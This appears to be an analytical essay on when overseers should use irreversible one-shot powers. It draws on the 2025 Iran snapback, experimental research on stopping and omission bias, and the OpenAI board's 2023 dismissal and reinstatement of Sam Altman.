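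Snapback was a one-shot power, because once the sanctions had returned there would be nothing left to restore. Iran had also warned that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal. If nobody used the power by October 18, 2025, it would expire, the old sanctions would end permanently, and the Council would take the Iranian nuclear issue off its agenda. The Council also declared that the deal set no precedent for any other country, so nobody could count on getting a similar power elsewhere.

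The United States lost the power long before that date. It left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but almost every other Council member held that it no longer had the right. That left Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, as the only holders that wanted to use it.

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. The E3 started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 and took part in long negotiations, but Iran refused two proposed settlements in 2022. By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while the deal allowed it 300 kilograms enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had been checking its programme.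 European Leadership Network's *A narrow path forward* reports that routine inspections had not resumed by August, so the E3's evidence was getting worse as their time ran out.

In July 2025, the E3 offered to extend Resolution 2231, including snapback, for a limited period if Iran resumed negotiations, met its obligations to the IAEA and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium. In a letter dated August 8, they told the UN that Iran had not replied and that they were ready to trigger snapback if no satisfactory solution was reached by the end of the month.

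The E3 triggered snapback on August 28. According to FDD's *E3 Triggers ‘Snapback’ Mechanism to Reimpose UN Sanctions on Iran* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, talks had failed and inspectors were still shut out. Because the process took thirty days, the E3 could have waited until about the middle of September and still finished before the power expired. In their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025), they promised to spend the thirty days discussing the extension, which was still on offer.

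No agreement came, and on September 19 a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed. China and Russia then proposed a draft resolution (UN Security Council, 2025) to extend the deal by six months, to April 18, 2026. The Council rejected it on September 26 by nine votes to four, with two abstentions (Iran International, *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback*, 2025). The sanctions returned the next day.

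A year later they were still legally in force, but nobody was monitoring them for the UN. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the Council had authorised a panel of experts to do so but never approved its members. On September 17, 2026, eleven of the 15 Council members voted to renew the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it. By then a war in Iran had lasted more than six months, and inspectors still could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA put at 440.9 kilograms.

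### Was snapback too early or too late?

Those who thought the E3 acted too early wanted to keep the threat of snapback in place. An analysis published by PubAffairs Bruxelles that summer argued for an extension because the E3 would lose their leverage whether they used snapback or let it expire. When the Council voted on the Chinese and Russian draft, Pakistan's representative called more time "a critically important prerequisite" for progress, according to the UN meeting record. More time might also have brought better evidence, since Iran and the IAEA had agreed on practical arrangements earlier that month.

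An extension is worth having if the overseer can learn something from it and still act afterwards. The E3's offer met both conditions, because it required Iran to meet its obligations to inspectors and kept snapback available. The first version of the Chinese and Russian draft failed the second condition. According to Security Council Report (2025), it appeared to bar the Council from acting on the issue for the whole six months, so the E3 would have kept snapback but been unable to use it. China and Russia removed that clause, but the draft still required nothing of Iran in return.

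Rejecting the amended draft was a closer call than the vote makes it look. The draft would have kept snapback available until April, and the new arrangements with the IAEA might have got inspectors back in. But the E3 had no assurance that inspectors would return, and Iran would have learned that it could get a deadline moved without giving anything up. Calling off snapback in September would have been reasonable if the inspectors had already been at work.

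An expert quoted in The Media Line's *A Complete U-Turn* warned that snapback would almost certainly cause talks to collapse and that war would probably start sooner. War did follow within about six months, but that is weak evidence that snapback caused it, because Israel and the United States had already attacked Iran in June, before snapback was used.

The case that the E3 acted too late starts with the six years Iran had already spent breaking the deal. Saving the power was sensible in 2019, because the early breaches were modest, the E3 had plenty of time left, and a much worse breach might have come later. But the uranium that caused worry in 2025 had accumulated while the E3 held back, so these were not separate dangers like those in the Cayley-Moser problem.

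By August 2022, when Iran refused the second settlement, further talks were unlikely to teach the E3 much about Iran's intentions. Over the next three years Iran enriched more uranium and the IAEA lost track of parts of the programme. The main defence of delaying snapback is that a threat works only until someone carries it out. *The risks of the draw* (2025), from the European think tank ECFR, describes how the E3 tried to use the threat of snapback to get Iran to make a deal with the United States. Using snapback in 2022 would have given up that leverage three years earlier, and might also have ended the remaining inspections. However, the threat produced no lasting concession in those three years, which weakens this defence.

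The E3 almost certainly acted when they did because the power was about to lapse. They wrote in August that they could not let the Council's decisions on Iran lapse without a solid agreement. If snapback had no end date, they would probably have kept threatening to use it. Acting because of a deadline isn't a mistake in itself, since an approaching end date lowers the threshold for using the power. But using a power on its last day still has to be better than never using it, and that depends on how much good the power can do. In the running example, if a halt prevented only half of the harm, the threshold on the last day would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, and an overseer at 0.3 should let the power lapse.

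Snapback was a weak power by 2025, because restored sanctions needed other countries to enforce them. The day after the E3 triggered it, Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France’s unlawful actions* (2025) called their action unlawful. *What Are “Snapback Sanctions” and What Comes Next?*, by the American lobby group J Street, predicted that the UN would not enforce the sanctions unless Russia and China changed their positions, though it said they might help persuade neutral countries not to buy Iranian arms. The missing panel of experts suggests that the prediction about enforcement was largely right. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, and *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the two countries were still resisting.

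But the E3 also had little left to lose. Iran had already abandoned the deal's main limits and shut out the inspectors, and snapback would have expired in October anyway. Even a small chance that the sanctions would slow Iran's purchases of weapons and nuclear equipment could justify using the power. The E3 lost more by continuing to wait after 2022, when inspectors were still in Iran and the country had far less enriched uranium.

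## How people time irreversible decisions in experiments

Nobody can prove that Britain, France and Germany used snapback too late, because we don't know what earlier use would have achieved. In a laboratory, experimenters set the odds and payoffs, so they can calculate the best time to act and measure how much earlier or later people act. They have found that people tend to commit to new projects too early and give up failing ones too late. A safety halt is partly like both decisions, because it stops a project but also uses up an option.

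### Starting something

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, tested the rule that an investor should wait until a project's value exceeds its cost by some margin. Participants could pay a fixed cost, once, for a project whose value moved up and down at random, and the opportunity could expire while they waited. The best margin differed between groups. Participants invested close to the best point on average when the margin was low, but too early when it was medium or high, though they waited longer in the groups where waiting was worth more. By the last block of 20 periods, they had come close to the best policy.

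People show similar impatience in experiments on the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order, can compare each one only with those already seen, and must hire or reject each on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, the employer should reject roughly the first 37 percent and then hire the first who is better than all of them.

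Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, found that people choosing from a sequence of applicants tend to stop searching too soon. They found the same in a later experiment in which participants didn't know how many applicants there would be. The usual version of the task unrealistically rewards only the best choice. Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy (2006), in *Sequential observation and selection with rank-dependent payoffs*, paid more for better applicants, and people still stopped too early in two experiments.

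Stopping a little early does hardly any harm, however. With many applicants, an employer who starts accepting after seeing a quarter of them gets the best one about 35 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent under the best policy. Starting after a tenth lowers the chance to 23 percent.

An overseer would make the equivalent mistake by using a one-shot power on an early, milder danger. People may also relax their standards at the wrong pace. Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020) found in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* that a standard that loosens by the same amount at each step describes people's choices well. In the Cayley-Moser problem, by contrast, the best standard stays high for most of the series and drops steeply at the end.

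### Stopping something

Under real options theory, an owner should keep a losing project for a while, because it may recover and can't be reopened once closed. In *Holding on for too long?*, Sandri, Schade and colleagues (2010) had entrepreneurs and other people choose when to close a project. Most of them seemed to understand the value of waiting, but they held on even longer than the theoretical optimum. The entrepreneurs did much the same as everyone else.

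One possible reason is that owners misjudge how the project is doing. In *Equity stakes and exit*, Elfenbein, Knott and Croson (2017) had some participants receive a firm's cash flows and decide whether to continue, and paid others only for judging its profitability. The owners' exit decisions were nearly optimal given their beliefs, but having a stake distorted those beliefs. The cause isn't settled, though, and *When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures?*, which describes a paid online experiment with 422 adults, disputes the usual view that optimism and attitudes to risk explain when people quit.

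People do not always quit late. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 contests in which participants played firms in an overcrowded market, each hoping their rival would leave. Participants left at close to the times theory predicts, and describing the payoffs as losses rather than gains made little difference.

A board deciding whether to halt its own company's product is in much the same position as the owners studied by Elfenbein and colleagues. A regulator usually has no money in the product, so there is less reason to expect it to delay in this way. But an agency that has approved a product, as the FAA had approved the 737 MAX, may also be slow to see the product's faults.

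### Paying to prevent a breakdown

The experiment closest to an overseer's decision is about machine maintenance. Tan and Basten (2026), in *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, had 180 students at a Chinese university run an imaginary machine for 20 rounds. The machine earned 1 yuan at each stage, and the screen showed its current chance of breaking down, which rose during the round. A student could pay 1 yuan to end the round safely or wait and risk losing 4, 6 or 10 yuan, depending on the group. Paying is better than waiting once the chance of a breakdown times the loss is more than 1 yuan.

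| Loss from a breakdown | Chance of breakdown at which students should pay | Chance at which they paid | Rounds ending in breakdown under the best policy | Rounds that did end in breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 17% | 72% | 54% |
| 6 | 17% | 16% | 43% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 18% | 40% |

The students paid too early when the loss was small and too late when it was large. Raising the loss from 4 to 10 should have lowered their threshold by 15 percentage points, but lowered it by only 2. Waiting too long reduced earnings more than paying too early did. Students facing the loss of 10 earned about a third less than they would have under the best policy, while those facing the loss of 4 earned 9 percent less.

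This result is worrying for one-shot powers, which people usually reserve for the largest losses. But ten yuan and four yuan are both small sums, and an overseer may see more difference between a product recall and a catastrophe than the students saw between those two amounts.

The students also let the risk of a breakdown climb higher before acting when it could grow faster, although the speed shouldn't have affected their threshold. Those facing a loss of 4 waited until the risk reached 17 percent when it could rise by up to 5 points per stage, and 27 percent when it could rise by up to 15.

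In another version, the chance of a breakdown stayed at 10 percent throughout. That was below the threshold for the losses involved, so students should never have paid. They paid in 119 of 500 rounds when the loss was 4 and in 157 of 480 when it was 6, most often around the sixth to eighth stage, though only the time they had waited had changed. Tan and Basten think the main cause is that people anticipate regret, both at paying needlessly and at having waited too long. An overseer who gets nervous simply because a system has run for many months would make the same mistake or a worse one, since months without trouble are some evidence of safety.

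### Harm by acting and harm by waiting

Many people would rather let harm happen than cause an equal or smaller harm, a preference known as omission bias. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would remove that risk but might kill some children. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine with a risk of death below 10 in 10,000. Most people's limits were well below 9 in 10,000 and averaged about 5, and some people would accept no risk at all.

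Those reluctant parents in effect counted a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from flu. An overseer who did the same in the running example would count the halt as a loss of 40 instead of 20. They would then keep waiting after two alarms, like the overseer who feared for their credibility.

There is some evidence that omission bias affects real decisions. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) linked it to whether parents had vaccinated their children against whooping cough. But the survey went to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, and those readers may have had unusually strong views.

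The main criticism of this research comes from Connolly and Reb, who doubt in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* that it shows a general bias. Critics have objected that asking people to balance numerical risks is an odd way to find out whether they would vaccinate, and that beliefs about vaccines may influence the answers. More recent evidence supports the second objection. In *Biases in medical decision-making*, Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues (2026) asked 748 people in Britain about imaginary vaccines and treatments with the same risks. Reported side effects influenced answers more for vaccines than for treatments, and much of the difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for attitudes to vaccination and anxiety about illness.

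Omission bias also appears in stories unrelated to vaccines. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated a classic experiment from 1991 with 313 Americans. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the salad dressing. Some participants read that he recommended the dressing, and others that he kept quiet while his opponent ordered it. Those who read about the recommendation judged him more harshly. The effect was moderate, and the average participant in that group was harsher than about two-thirds of the other group. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a record of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 1991 experiment.

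The tennis story suggests that an overseer who expects blame has a reason to prefer inaction, but it is about blaming someone who means harm, so it doesn't show what a well-meaning overseer would choose. Officials whose job is to protect the public may instead expect more blame for doing nothing, as the warning to the CDC's director about unused swine flu vaccine suggests. Jamison and colleagues' participants also associated inaction with slightly more regret than action, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from earlier work.

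### Waiting for somebody else to act

When several people could act, each may hope that another will. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one person makes a sacrifice, but each would rather it were someone else. *Let George Do It* illustrates it with a hazard that nobody reports because everyone believes someone else will call.

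In theory, a larger group is less safe when any one member can prevent a harm to all. Suppose that a member who acts loses 20 and spares every member a loss of 100. Members will leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting have the same expected loss. The expected loss from waiting is 100 times the probability that nobody else acts, so that probability has to be 20 percent. In a group of two, each member then acts with a probability of 80 percent, and neither acts 4 percent of the time. In a group of ten, each acts with a probability of only 16 percent, and nobody acts 17 percent of the time.

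In experiments, people volunteer less often in larger groups, but the groups usually don't fail more often, meaning that nobody volunteers. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that such failures became rarer as groups grew. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) similarly concludes from the wider literature that experiments typically find no increase in failures.

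*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) describes an experiment with 80 people in Copenhagen. A "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Each bystander chose how long to wait before helping if nobody else had.

| Bystanders in the group | Choices to help at once | Victims helped at once | Victims helped eventually |
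|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | 61% | 75% |
| Two | 18% | 34% | 93% |
| Four | 11% | 34% | 98% |

About 30 percent of the bystanders never helped, so a victim with one bystander sometimes got no help, while a group of four nearly always included someone willing to help. But victims in the larger groups were less likely to get help immediately. That matters little if the harm grows by a point a second, but a great deal if all of it could come in the first second.

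The finding applies best to powers that any one person can use, such as an insider's disclosure. A board, by contrast, needs a majority to act. If each member of a five-person board independently has a 70 percent chance of being willing to act, there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least one member is willing but only an 84 percent chance that a majority is.

Campos-Mercade's bystanders also knew exactly how much the victim was losing. In a real emergency, people may take others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong, which could be why riders walked past the man trapped in the escalator near Boston. And if nobody is sure of the danger, a larger group is more likely to include someone who acts on a false alarm. If each of ten insiders has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a safe system is dangerous, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will.

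### Practice, feedback and expertise

Laboratory participants play for small sums. Tan and Basten's students earned about 51 yuan for an hour, and the people in Copenhagen earned about 18 euros. Directors and regulators have much stronger reasons to think carefully, but they also have careers to protect, and the experiments can't show which affects their timing more. Most participants also decide alone, while a board can argue about the evidence first.

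Expertise may not help much. The entrepreneurs in Sandri and colleagues' experiment held on too long, as the other participants did. Tan and Basten also ran their game with 39 researchers and practitioners in machine maintenance, who responded about as little to the size of the loss as the students did. This second test is weak because the players were unpaid and each version had only seven or eight of them.

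Practice probably matters more, although the evidence is mixed. Several studies of the secretary problem, including Seale and Rapoport's, found no improvement with repetition. *Learning To Stop Searching*, by Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, found that thousands of players improved dramatically within a few games and soon came close to the best possible results. An overseer with a one-shot power has no earlier uses to learn from. Bank supervisors deal with many failing banks and still often close them late, but they face political pressures that laboratory participants don't.

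Feedback can also come too late. Egberts, Engel and Fairfield (2024), in *Out of Sight is Out of Mind?*, put people in groups of four for 20 rounds and let them do something that earned them money but harmed the whole group. The total harm was the same in every version, but in some it built up slowly. In those versions, the harmful activity grew faster over time, even though the experimenters had explained the delay and tested whether participants understood it. People cut back only after they had lost money in a round themselves, and this accounted for the difference between the versions. An overseer guarding against a single catastrophe may not get a small loss first as a warning.

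Simulated cases could give an overseer some of the missing practice, because they can show what would have happened if the overseer had acted earlier or later. A few exercises may not be enough, since Oprea and colleagues' participants needed dozens of rounds to learn to wait. The simulations would also have to include real dangers and false alarms. Otherwise, the overseer would learn to always act or always wait.

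## Removing a chief executive: whether the decision will hold

A board's decision to dismiss a chief executive holds only if other people go along with it, whereas the machine in Tan and Basten's experiment stopped when a student paid to stop it. Somebody has to run the company the next morning, the staff have to take orders from that person, and investors have to keep funding it. If enough of them refuse, the board has to back down, even if it was right and had full legal authority.

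Using a power is justified if the danger is great enough to outweigh the loss from using it. It is feasible if the people who must carry out the decision will accept it. The thresholds so far assume that a halt always takes effect. Suppose the halt in the running example might not hold, and that a failed halt still causes a loss of 20 and prevents nothing. With a 0.3 probability of danger, halting today is better than never halting only if the halt has at least a 67 percent chance of holding, because the expected loss it prevents is then 0.3 × 0.67 × 100, or about 20. An overseer who doubts that the halt will hold should look for support before acting, or not act.

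### Why support depends on what others will do

Economists study this problem with games of regime change, in which a bank, a currency peg or a government survives unless enough people turn against it. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) starts from a simple version in which each person decides whether to attack the existing arrangement. Those who attack gain if it falls and lose if it survives, and those who stay out get nothing either way. So a person should attack only if success is likely enough, which depends on how many others attack.

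Suppose a board has dismissed a chief executive, and the staff are deciding whether to sign a letter threatening to resign unless he returns. The board will give in if at least half the staff sign. Someone who signs gains 40 if the letter works but loses 60 if it fails, because the new management will remember who signed. Signing is therefore worthwhile only if the letter has at least a 60 percent chance of working. With the same opinion of the chief executive, the staff might all sign and bring him back, or none might sign and the dismissal would hold, depending on what they expect each other to do.

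*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) shows how to predict which of these will happen. It assumes that each person has slightly different private information. If that information is very accurate, people behave as though the share of others who will join is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 percent. In the example, each employee therefore acts as though there is a 50 percent chance that at least half of the staff will sign. Employees need that chance to be 60 percent before they will sign, so nobody signs and the dismissal holds.

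Suppose another company offers a job to anyone who resigns, so that signing a failed letter loses only 10. Signing is worthwhile if the letter has a 20 percent chance of working. Everybody signs, and the letter would work even if the board gave in only after 80 percent of the staff had signed. The job offer reverses the outcome without changing anyone's opinion of the chief executive.

Morris and Shin also explain why public news has more influence than private news of the same quality. An employee who privately hears a good reason for the dismissal learns something about the chief executive. If the board announces the reason to everyone, the employee also learns that colleagues have heard it and are less likely to sign. Public support for the chief executive has the opposite effect, because the employee learns that colleagues have seen it and are more likely to sign.

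In the model, all employees are alike and choose at the same moment. In a real company, people sign a letter one after another and look at the names already on it, so a few senior people can have far more influence than the same number of other employees.

### Secrecy and preparation

A board planning to dismiss its chief executive has good reason to keep the plan secret. A chief executive who hears of it can lobby the directors, try to change who sits on the board, or prepare the staff to resist. But once the board announces its decision, it needs allies who know the reasons and are willing to repeat them, and it can't recruit those allies in advance without revealing some of the plan.

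The running example can show how much risk of a leak is worth taking. Suppose a halt today has an 80 percent chance of holding, which gives an expected loss of 26. A month spent quietly finding allies would raise that chance to 95 percent, but if the plan leaks, the overseer loses the power. Counting the extra month of danger, preparing has an expected loss of about 22.6 if a leak is impossible and 30 if a leak is certain. Preparing is therefore better than halting today if the chance of a leak is below about 46 percent.

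Some preparation carries little risk of a leak. A board can check its evidence, choose an interim leader, and draft a full explanation for the staff without telling anyone who might object. It can also decide what to tell its largest investor and when.

### A year of waiting for a majority

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman the president and Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent directors. The fullest evidence about how the board came to dismiss Altman is sworn testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accuses it of abandoning its charitable purpose.

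The witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, have each since founded a rival AI company. Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion when he testified at the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning" because removal "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. With the three independent directors, he then had exactly the four votes he needed. According to Reuters, he said at the trial in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence.

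After Sutskever raised his concerns with the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

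Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. In his memo, Sutskever named other people who could confirm parts of the story, but he didn't speak to them and knew of no director who had. When a lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked the colleague and admitted he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

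Many screenshots from one colleague are closer to a single warning than to several independent ones. But the independent directors also had evidence of their own. In testimony played in court, Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner said that no single act had led to the dismissal. The directors described "a pattern of behavior" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

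### Five days in November

On November 16, 2023, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day in a short statement. They wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no examples. They had not consulted the largest investors, according to Fortune (2023). Brockman resigned in protest. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected the staff to cheer, but he hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way".

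McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". At a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would go against its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he didn't think these were extreme enough.

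The directors also looked for allies outside the company. That weekend they spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Murati could have done more than anyone to make the dismissal hold. She was the new chief executive, the staff knew her, and she had supplied much of the evidence. But according to Toner's testimony in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would serve. Toner thought Murati was the one who could do that. She said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". Murati also seemed "totally uninterested"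 in telling her team that her own complaints had helped bring about the dismissal, Toner said.

Murati gave a different account, testifying that Altman had created chaos and had at times deceived her, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She called her concerns "completely management related" and said the board had not followed a process people could trust. Her account is plausible, because an insider can supply evidence against the boss without agreeing to defend a dismissal. The directors seem to have counted on her support without securing it.

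By the early hours of Monday, November 20, the directors had explained themselves to Murati, who texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". The staff had still heard almost nothing. The directors then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days.

Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had meanwhile agreed to hire Altman and offered to match the pay of any employees who followed him. As with the job offer in the coordination example, an employee who threatened to resign no longer risked being out of work, and everyone knew that everyone else had the same offer. Hundreds of employees were also posting hearts online for Altman, so each could see how many others supported him.

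More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report on a talk Murati gave in June 2026. Murati's name came first on the letter, which complained that the board had replaced her "against the best interests of the company". Few of the signatories can have known how much of the case against Altman had come from her.

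Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At the trial he said he had changed sides to save the company, and called doing so a "Hail Mary" (Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*). That fits the coordination model, in which someone who comes to expect a decision to fail has little reason to keep supporting it, even if they still think it was right.

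On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed. The directors' legal authority had not changed during the five-day dispute. With Altman and Brockman off the board, the three independent directors could still outvote Sutskever and could lawfully have refused to rehire Altman.

Altman would return only if the old board was replaced by one that would work with him, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyer showed the jury texts in which Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, discussed who should be on the new board. Taylor became its chair. Altman replied that he had needed reassurances about the new board, and that the old board had made the appointments (WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*). Nadella said he and his colleagues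 had discussed 14 candidates, at least two of whom they vetoed, though he described their input as suggestions (WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

A failed removal can make the next one harder even if all the directors are new. In Angeletos and colleagues' model, an arrangement that survives an attack looks stronger to everyone, so another attack is less likely until people learn something new. Anyone at OpenAI considering whether to support another removal knows that the last one failed.

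### The company's review and Altman's account

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that trust between the previous board and Altman had broken down, and that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons for dismissing him. It also found that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, holding a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

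OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She is not neutral, since she is close to Musk and has four children with him. The new board was not neutral either, since it owed its existence to Altman's return. The finding that the old board rushed is easier to trust because Sutskever agrees. He blamed the directors' inexperience and, at the trial, poor legal advice.

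A board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive for much less than conduct that mandates removal, so the finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate it doesn't show that dismissing him was unreasonable. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a nonprofit's board may dismiss its chief executive if it decides that the executive is not advancing the mission.

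WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so it is an odd example of a safety power. It is still relevant because OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the company, including how it tested its models. If they couldn't believe him, they couldn't tell whether there was a danger. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

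Altman denies that he misled anyone. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, and he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He called it an "incredible betrayal" for which the directors gave him hardly any justification (Quartz (2026)). If he is right, the dismissal was a false alarm, and a proper inquiry might have shown that. Four people who worked closely with him testified otherwise. Their accounts overlap because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, but Toner and McCauley also described what they had seen themselves as directors.

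### Too early, too late or badly carried out

Those who think the board acted too early can point to the unchecked memo. A few weeks would have been enough to interview the people Sutskever had named and to find out whether Murati would support the decision. No particular disaster was about to happen, so waiting would have added little risk.

But if the directors had waited, they might have lost their majority. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If she had left and an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three against three. The directors were right to think that their power might not last, but that doesn't explain why they had so little ready to tell the staff.

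The argument that the board acted too late is that people had come to depend much more on Altman. Murati put her complaints about his management in writing in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft did not make its $10 billion investment until 2023, and Altman was much less famous in 2022. Dismissing him then would have upset fewer people, with less money at stake.

Sutskever didn't have the board votes to remove Altman in 2022. By the time enough directors had left to give him a majority, the company's success had tied its staff and its largest investor to Altman. So there may never have been a time when the board would have voted to remove Altman and everyone else would have accepted it. An overseer who counts only the board's votes can easily miss this.

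Murati, Nadella and Sutskever all criticised how the board carried out the dismissal, and the staff's letter attacked "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". Nadella, who called the dismissal "amateur city", said he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had failed to be candid about. These complaints give only some support to the view that the decision was well timed but badly carried out, because people who dislike a decision often find it easier to object to the procedure. Microsoft would have wanted to protect its investment however well the directors explained themselves.

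Even so, bad execution probably did the most damage. The directors had put their effort into winning the vote and hardly any into preparing for what would follow. They could have prepared a statement with two or three examples they had checked themselves. They could have asked Murati whether she would defend the decision in public, and chosen another interim chief executive if she would not. They could also have put Altman on leave while a law firm investigated. On the first day they would then have had to justify only an inquiry, and if the staff had rebelled, they could have ended his leave without giving up their seats. None of this would have guaranteed success against Microsoft's offer.

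Sutskever's year of waiting shows how easy this mistake is to make. He understood that removal had to be feasible, but he took that to mean having a majority on the board. He worked with the staff every day and might have learned more from their experience than from any screenshot. He could also have learned much about their loyalty to Altman without revealing the plan.

### Why boards rarely dismiss chief executives

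Other boards usually make the opposite mistake, if the economist Lucian Taylor is right. In 2010 he tried to explain why large American companies dismiss only about 2 percent of their chief executives each year. In his model, a board gradually learns from profits how able its chief executive is, and can replace them at a cost. He found that this cost would have to be at least $200 million for the average company to explain why boards dismiss so few chief executives.

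Taylor estimated that most of this was not a cost to shareholders. Directors acted as if dismissal were far more expensive than it was, perhaps because they were friendly with the chief executive or found the process unpleasant. If they had ignored that extra cost, the companies would have been worth about 3 percent more. Boards in the model already take into account what they would learn by waiting, so the value of waiting can't explain their reluctance.

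The 2 percent figure probably leaves out many people who resigned under pressure. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen estimated that between 38 and 55 percent of all departures would not have happened if the company had done well, a measure that doesn't require sorting forced departures from voluntary ones. Boards may therefore remove chief executives more often than the count of dismissals suggests, by arranging quiet exits that everyone can accept. Such an exit is also much more likely to hold, because the chief executive isn't urging staff to resist it.

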